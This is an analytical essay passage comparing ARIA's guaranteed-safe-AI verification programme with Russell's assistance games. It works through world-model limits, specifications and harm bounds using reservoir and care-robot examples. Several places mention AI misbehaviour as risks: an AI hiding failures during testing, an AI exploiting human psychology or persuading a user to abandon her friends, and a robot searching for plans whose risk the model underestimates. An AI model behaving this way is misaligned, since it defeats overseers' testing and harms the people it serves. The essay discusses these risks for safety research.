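ARIA has reported few results so far. It says the theory teams are to produce a dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. Several of their projects have already closed. In April 2026, two team leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, which is about combining certificates for the parts of a system into one for the whole. A project on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in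 the industry, built mathematical models and identified promising uses, but ARIA reports no savings or proven limits from it. ARIA has not yet named the winners of its first cybersecurity call. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each verified system, which should give the programme its first hard evidence.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dickson (2024) makes the most detailed case against the approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs need complete sets of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology do not supply for the situations that matter. For example, engineers used formal verification on the Perseverance rover's onboard computer system before it landed on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing, and a short circuit could still have ended the mission.

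Dickson's hardest example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. He thinks the proof would require simulating a virus inside a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even a perfect simulation would need a detailed description of the body to start from.

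Ammann replies that a model can be useful for safety without being exact. The model only needs to give a range that always contains the true outcome, as with the 25% to 40% for the reservoir. To rule out infection by a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a human body.

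Her general point is correct, but the example shows how hard it is to apply. Someone would have to establish that the check never misses a dangerous protein. A sequence can also be dangerous without helping a virus enter cells, for instance by coding for a toxin. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that biological proposals of this kind call for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

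Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, offers a more modest solution in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. That looks much more achievable, because the board would assess the biology and the proof would not have to cover it.

People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should include a range of possible actions for each person, and that the verifier should require safety for all of them. This avoids having to predict what anyone will do, but if the range is too wide, no useful guarantee can be proved. If the reservoir's engineers could not rule out a 50% chance of a rise in every hour, no distance from the brim would give them a useful long-term bound. Hatfield-Dodds expects this to be the usual outcome, and calls it "risible"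 to claim that people can build models both broad enough to be right and narrow enough to be useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is not very convincing, because an attacker has to predict only one route that works, while a safety model has to cover every route to harm. The AI's ability to predict events also would not give people a model they could read and check.

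The two sides disagree less about scope than their language suggests. Ammann says the approach suits areas with solid science and little chaos, such as grids and supply chains, but is not promising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point only to such closed areas when asked whether the idea is feasible, but talk about the dangers of AI in general when asked why it matters. In early 2025 he called the idea "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. His complaint was fair at the time, and the programme partly conceded it by turning to software. He welcomes verified software but does not think it can replace work on AI safety.

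He is less persuasive when he says that monitoring a running system would be pointless if its designers had a guarantee. The guarantee is conditional, so somebody has to check whether the condition still holds. But monitoring can be too slow. If the chance of a rise went from 1/3 to 40%, it would take about 200 hourly readings to distinguish the change clearly from ordinary variation. In a cloudburst, the reservoir could go from 14 steps below the brim to full in 14 hours.

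Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them and not a similar one with a defect or a back door. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, and tamper-resistant hardware. ARIA still lists this among the problems it wants researchers to solve.

### What cheap proofs change

Ammann correctly predicted that AI would make proofs much easier to find. As an example of rapid progress, she noted in early 2025 that AI systems could solve 63% of miniF2F, a set of school and competition problems in formal mathematics, up from 26% a year earlier. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic had published that September. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11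 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) presents a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

The effort of writing proofs was long the main obstacle to verified software, but these results suggest that it will soon matter much less. They do not help in the same way with world models. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A reader can check that this is the intended statement, and no measurement could refute it. For the reservoir, a proof checker will accept a correct argument whether it starts from a 1/3 chance of a rise or a 40% chance, and the engineers can only decide which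 to use by consulting records of the river. Dickson anticipated this in 2024, when he accepted that AI would help with proving but expected modelling and specification to remain the main difficulties.

AI can help there too, by drafting models, searching the scientific literature and finding cases in which a specification gives a surprising answer. Formalising a model may expose contradictions in it, as Axiom Math's work exposed errors in published proofs, but a model without contradictions can still be false. Proofs that take little effort are most useful to engineers who know they are unsure how the world works. These engineers can prove safety for a much wider range of possible worlds, though they still have to make sure the range includes the real one.

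## Where the two kinds of proof agree and where they differ

Dalrymple and colleagues name his work and Russell's as central examples of guaranteed safe AI. They also rank approaches on three scales, one each for the world model, the specification and the verifier. The rankings reflect how much safety an approach would give if it succeeded, so an ambitious idea that nobody has carried out can rank above a modest one that works.

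Level 7, the top of the specification scale, is a specification that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". In an assistance game, θ would be such a specification if it covered everything and the assistant learned it exactly. ARIA's original plan, in which AI systems draft specifications and people check every part, fits level 5. A hand-written limit on one kind of harm, such as a flood, fits level 3.

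ARIA placed the machine-learning strand it later cancelled at levels 7 to 9 on the verifier scale. It first wanted only sound bounds, then decided to accept estimates that become correct only with unlimited computing time, provided the method also searched actively for failures. This change allowed level 7, one below what Dalrymple and colleagues require for a strong guarantee. Russell's results fall at different levels. People can read and check the proof of the off-switch theorem, as level 10 requires, but the theorem describes an ideal player. For a real assistant, such as the one Laidlaw and colleagues trained to build houses in Minecraft, there are only test results, which belong near the bottom of the scale.

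Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the assistance game as a possible source of specifications. They suggest that one could verify an AI within the game, and that a natural requirement would be for the AI to be provably beneficial to the person. Formally, the specification could assign a score of 1 if the person can expect at least as much reward with the AI as with an idle assistant, and 0 otherwise. But the world model would then have to describe how the person's behaviour relates to their preferences. They warn that many of the difficulties of reward learning, which tries to infer a reward from data, would carry over.

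### What both sides accept

Neither side thinks testing is enough. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ammann gives two reasons why a long series of good test results may mislead. An AI might hide its failures during the tests, and a powerful one might change the world so much that the tests no longer resemble it. More tests of the same kind would not help with either problem.

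Both kinds of proof rest on stated assumptions. They also both need a model of the AI's surroundings, because a rule about the AI's outputs alone cannot express whether anyone gets hurt.

An assistance game handles uncertainty by averaging over the possibilities, while ARIA's verifier has to allow for the worst of them. If the chance of an accident seems equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.1%, an assistant would plan with 0.06%, but a verifier would have to assume 0.1%. Like Russell, Dalrymple and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the goal itself, through a probability distribution over specifications.

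### A kind of agent or a particular system

A theorem about assistance games covers every machine that plays the game well enough, whoever builds it, while a certificate covers one policy, in one world model, against one specification. If the developer retrains the policy, someone has to verify it again. Dalrymple and colleagues expect repeat verification to take less work over time, because developers could reuse the specifications and verification methods.

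Russell's theorem would not need renewing, but the buyer of a household robot could not learn from it whether that robot plays the game well. Someone would have to show that the robot's policy is close to the best one and that its prior includes the buyer's real preferences. In Carey's sign error, described earlier, the theorem remained true but did not apply to the faulty machine. To prove that a particular robot meets the theorem's conditions, Russell would need a verifier of the kind ARIA wants.

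A certificate can also cover systems that are not agents. The firewall in ARIA's current plans does not infer anyone's preferences, so the assistance-game model does not apply to it. A certificate can also cover a whole system when nobody can define correct behaviour for each part. For example, engineers can define what it means for a car to hit a pedestrian, although they cannot specify exactly which patterns of pixels show one.

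### The most good or a limit on harm

Suppose that a household robot could lift a frail woman out of her chair. With probability 0.99 this helps her and is worth +10. With probability 0.01 it injures her and is worth −100. The expected value is

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9.

An assistant that has these figures and maximises her expected reward will lift her. If the specification limits the chance of injury to 0.1%, a verifier will reject the lift because the risk is ten times the limit. Doing nothing passes and gives her a reward of 0. It also meets the standard in Russell's slides, since she is no worse off than without a robot, but it fails the standard in his book, which requires nearly the best possible result.

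A robot can also stay within the safety limit and leave her worse off. For example, it might injure nobody but wake her every night to ask whether she needs anything, lowering her utility by 1 each time. Proving that a robot is safe therefore does not prove that it benefits her, or vice versa.

Designers can ask for both. Suppose the robot could use a hoist, which is slower and worth only +6 when it works, but injures her just 0.05% of the time. The hoist is worth

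0.9995 × 6 − 0.0005 × 100 ≈ 5.9

and is the best option that passes. The limit costs her 3 points on average and makes an injury twenty times less likely. By her own valuation this is a bad trade, because the −100 already accounts for how much she minds being injured. The case for the limit is that the valuation may be wrong, or that other people have a stake in the outcome.

The limit must also account for how often the robot acts. With one lift a day and a 1% risk each time, the chance of at least one injury in a year is 97%. Even at the 0.1% limit, it is 31%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society set a different yearly limit on how often each size of harm may occur.

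They also require a specification that the system can satisfy completely, to "relieve optimisation pressure". A machine that maximises an unlimited reward keeps searching for higher-scoring plans, and Goodhart's law causes the most harm among those plans. A machine that only has to keep the risk of injury below 0.1% can stop searching once it finds a plan that does so. A reward function can serve as a specification only if it has a maximum.

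The specification itself no longer rewards extremes, but the task still pushes the robot towards the limit of what the verifier allows. If the robot gets a higher score for faster lifts, it will search for the fastest one that passes. That search favours plans whose risk the world model underestimates, because they are fast and look safe.

### Learned preferences or written limits

To calculate the lift's expected value, the robot has to know how bad an injury is compared with the benefit of getting up. The lift is worth 8.9 if an injury is worth −100 but −10.1 if an injury is worth −2,000, and it breaks even when an injury is worth −990. A robot that has only seen the woman accept help and avoid injury cannot tell these cases apart, however long it watches, because she would behave the same way in both.

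Russell helped to establish this kind of limit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), which he wrote with Skalse and three others, is one of several works that Dalrymple and colleagues cite for the finding that most data sources cannot identify a unique reward, even with infinite data. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. But whether the robot should lift her depends on how the ambiguity about the injury is resolved.

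In an assistance game, the robot could reduce it by asking her whether she would accept a 1% risk. However, people often misjudge small probabilities, so the robot would need a model of her mistakes to interpret the answer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many reward-learning methods are highly sensitive to such modelling assumptions.

A limit on harm needs less information. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a definition under which, roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. An injury counts as harm whether it is worth −100 or −2,000, because both are below the default. But a bruise and a broken hip count equally unless they have separate limits. To choose the default and the 0.1% sensibly, the people who write the specification still have to judge how bad an injury is compared with going without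 help, though the robot no longer does.

There may be no complete answer for either of them to find. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility function ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number. If Berlin is right, some outcomes cannot be ranked against each other, and the "true" utility function that an assistant tries to learn does not exist. The woman may value both her safety and her independence without any fixed rate of exchange between them. In the mathematics of the game, the assistant can be uncertain about which utility function she has, but not about whether she has one.

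Spizzirri treats Berlin's view as settled, though philosophers dispute it. Even if it is correct, an assistant can help a person when one option is better in every way that matters to her. But a theorem that she is "better off" would have no clear meaning for outcomes she cannot rank. A weaker theorem might guarantee only that the assistant never chooses an outcome she ranks below having no assistant.

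The objection applies to any fixed specification, including ARIA's. In the reservoir example from the previous section, with a 1/3 chance that the water rises each hour, cutting the permitted flood risk from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ means keeping the water 17 steps below the brim instead of 14. Whoever sets the limit has to weigh the water farmers lose against the safety people downstream gain. But Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often good enough for tools with a narrow task and outside monitoring. ARIA's first cybersecurity projects are much closer to that description than a household robot is.

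In its 2026 thesis, ARIA treats the choice of specifications as a research problem. It wants groups of people to deliberate over which risks are acceptable, and it is interested in "quantitative bargaining solutions" that combine their preferences even when information about them is incomplete. The specifications should be close to "what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Like Russell, ARIA therefore has to infer what people want from imperfect evidence, but it plans to do so through human deliberation rather than by having a machine watch their behaviour.

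The best-known bargaining solution, due to the mathematician John Nash, shows what this might involve. Suppose farmers and villagers negotiate over how many steps below the brim, k, to keep the water. The farmers' gain from a deal is 24 − k and the villagers' gain is k − 14, while no deal is worth 0 to either group. Nash's solution maximises the product

(24 − k)(k − 14),

which gives k = 19. Multiplying the farmers' numbers by ten would not change the answer, so nobody has to compare a farmer's gain with a villager's. But each group still needs a consistent scale of its own, which Berlin's argument puts in doubt. The groups may also have a reason to mislead. If the farmers claimed that their gain was only 20 − k, the answer would move to 17, in their favour. The basic assistance game avoids this problem because it has one person, who shares a reward with the machine and gains nothing by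 deceiving it.

Written limits have the clear advantage that outsiders can read them, while a learned reward usually sits inside a neural network that nobody can interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that readable specifications allow democratic oversight, and that certificates could help parties cooperate even if they distrust each other, much as inspections have helped countries agree on nuclear treaties. But written limits can go out of date. An assistant can notice that the woman has become weaker and adjust how it lifts her, whereas a limit written for her earlier condition stays the same until someone revises it. In the paper's own sketch of a household robot, the robot is meant to adapt to each person's special needs, which would require some way of learning them.

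### Whether the AI has to be built to the theory

Russell's theorems apply only to a machine whose own decisions follow the assistance game, at least approximately. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an AI produced by any method, even one nobody can interpret, as long as the verifier establishes that its policy or output meets the specification. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Ammann describes the world model as conceptually separate from the AI, so false beliefs inside a black-box AI cannot corrupt the standard used to verify it.

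The two kinds of proof differ most for AI that talks to people. An assistant learns through contact with the person it serves, but Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the approach as meant for AI that may no longer be safe to interact with directly, because it could model human psychology and exploit it. An untrusted AI can design a firewall without speaking to anyone, while a household robot has to deal with the woman every day. One commenter asks how anyone would write a specification that rules out such exploitation. This is difficult because a limit on injuries, for example, would not stop the robot from persuading her to give up her friends.

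A developer could combine the two approaches by training a black-box system with any method and then proving that the system is beneficial within an assistance game. The developer would not have to trust the training, but would still need an accurate model of the person being assisted.

ARIA's workflow also depends on AI more than the term "untrusted" suggests. ARIA says its approach doesn't require blind trust in AI agents, but that how much it can gain from them depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are". A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, but it will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. If an AI drafts the robot's specification and defines an injury as a broken bone, a robot that burns people can pass. ARIA is funding ways to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples in a specification, but they will have less to find if the AI drafts it well.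 The programme would therefore benefit from AI that understands what people mean and tries to achieve it, which is the subject of Russell's research.

### What developers should have to prove

The 2024 paper, which Russell co-signed, also argues that regulation should require developers to demonstrate quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems above some threshold of risk or capability, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence. This approach is modelled on the certification of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices.

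This is a demand for proof in ARIA's sense, since it concerns how often a particular system causes harm. A company could meet it without using an assistance game or showing that anyone is better off. It is also broader than a demand for mathematical proof, because Dalrymple and colleagues allow a safety case to draw on theory and experiment. If the robot performed 3,000 independent lifts without an injury, for instance, its maker could be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.1% under the same conditions. Showing that the risk was below one in a million would take about three million injury-free lifts. Nobody can run such trials for a catastrophe that must not happen even once, so the argument has to rest on a model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect models to become necessary for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of autonomy.

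A regulator can reasonably ask for less than Russell's theorem. Aviation authorities check that an aircraft is safe and let passengers decide whether the trip is worth taking. A buyer can likewise decide for herself whether she wants a robot. This works less well for a product that changes what its users want, as Russell believes social media algorithms do, because the fact that users keep using it is then poor evidence that they are better off. A limit on harm would help only if whoever set it had counted such changes as harm.
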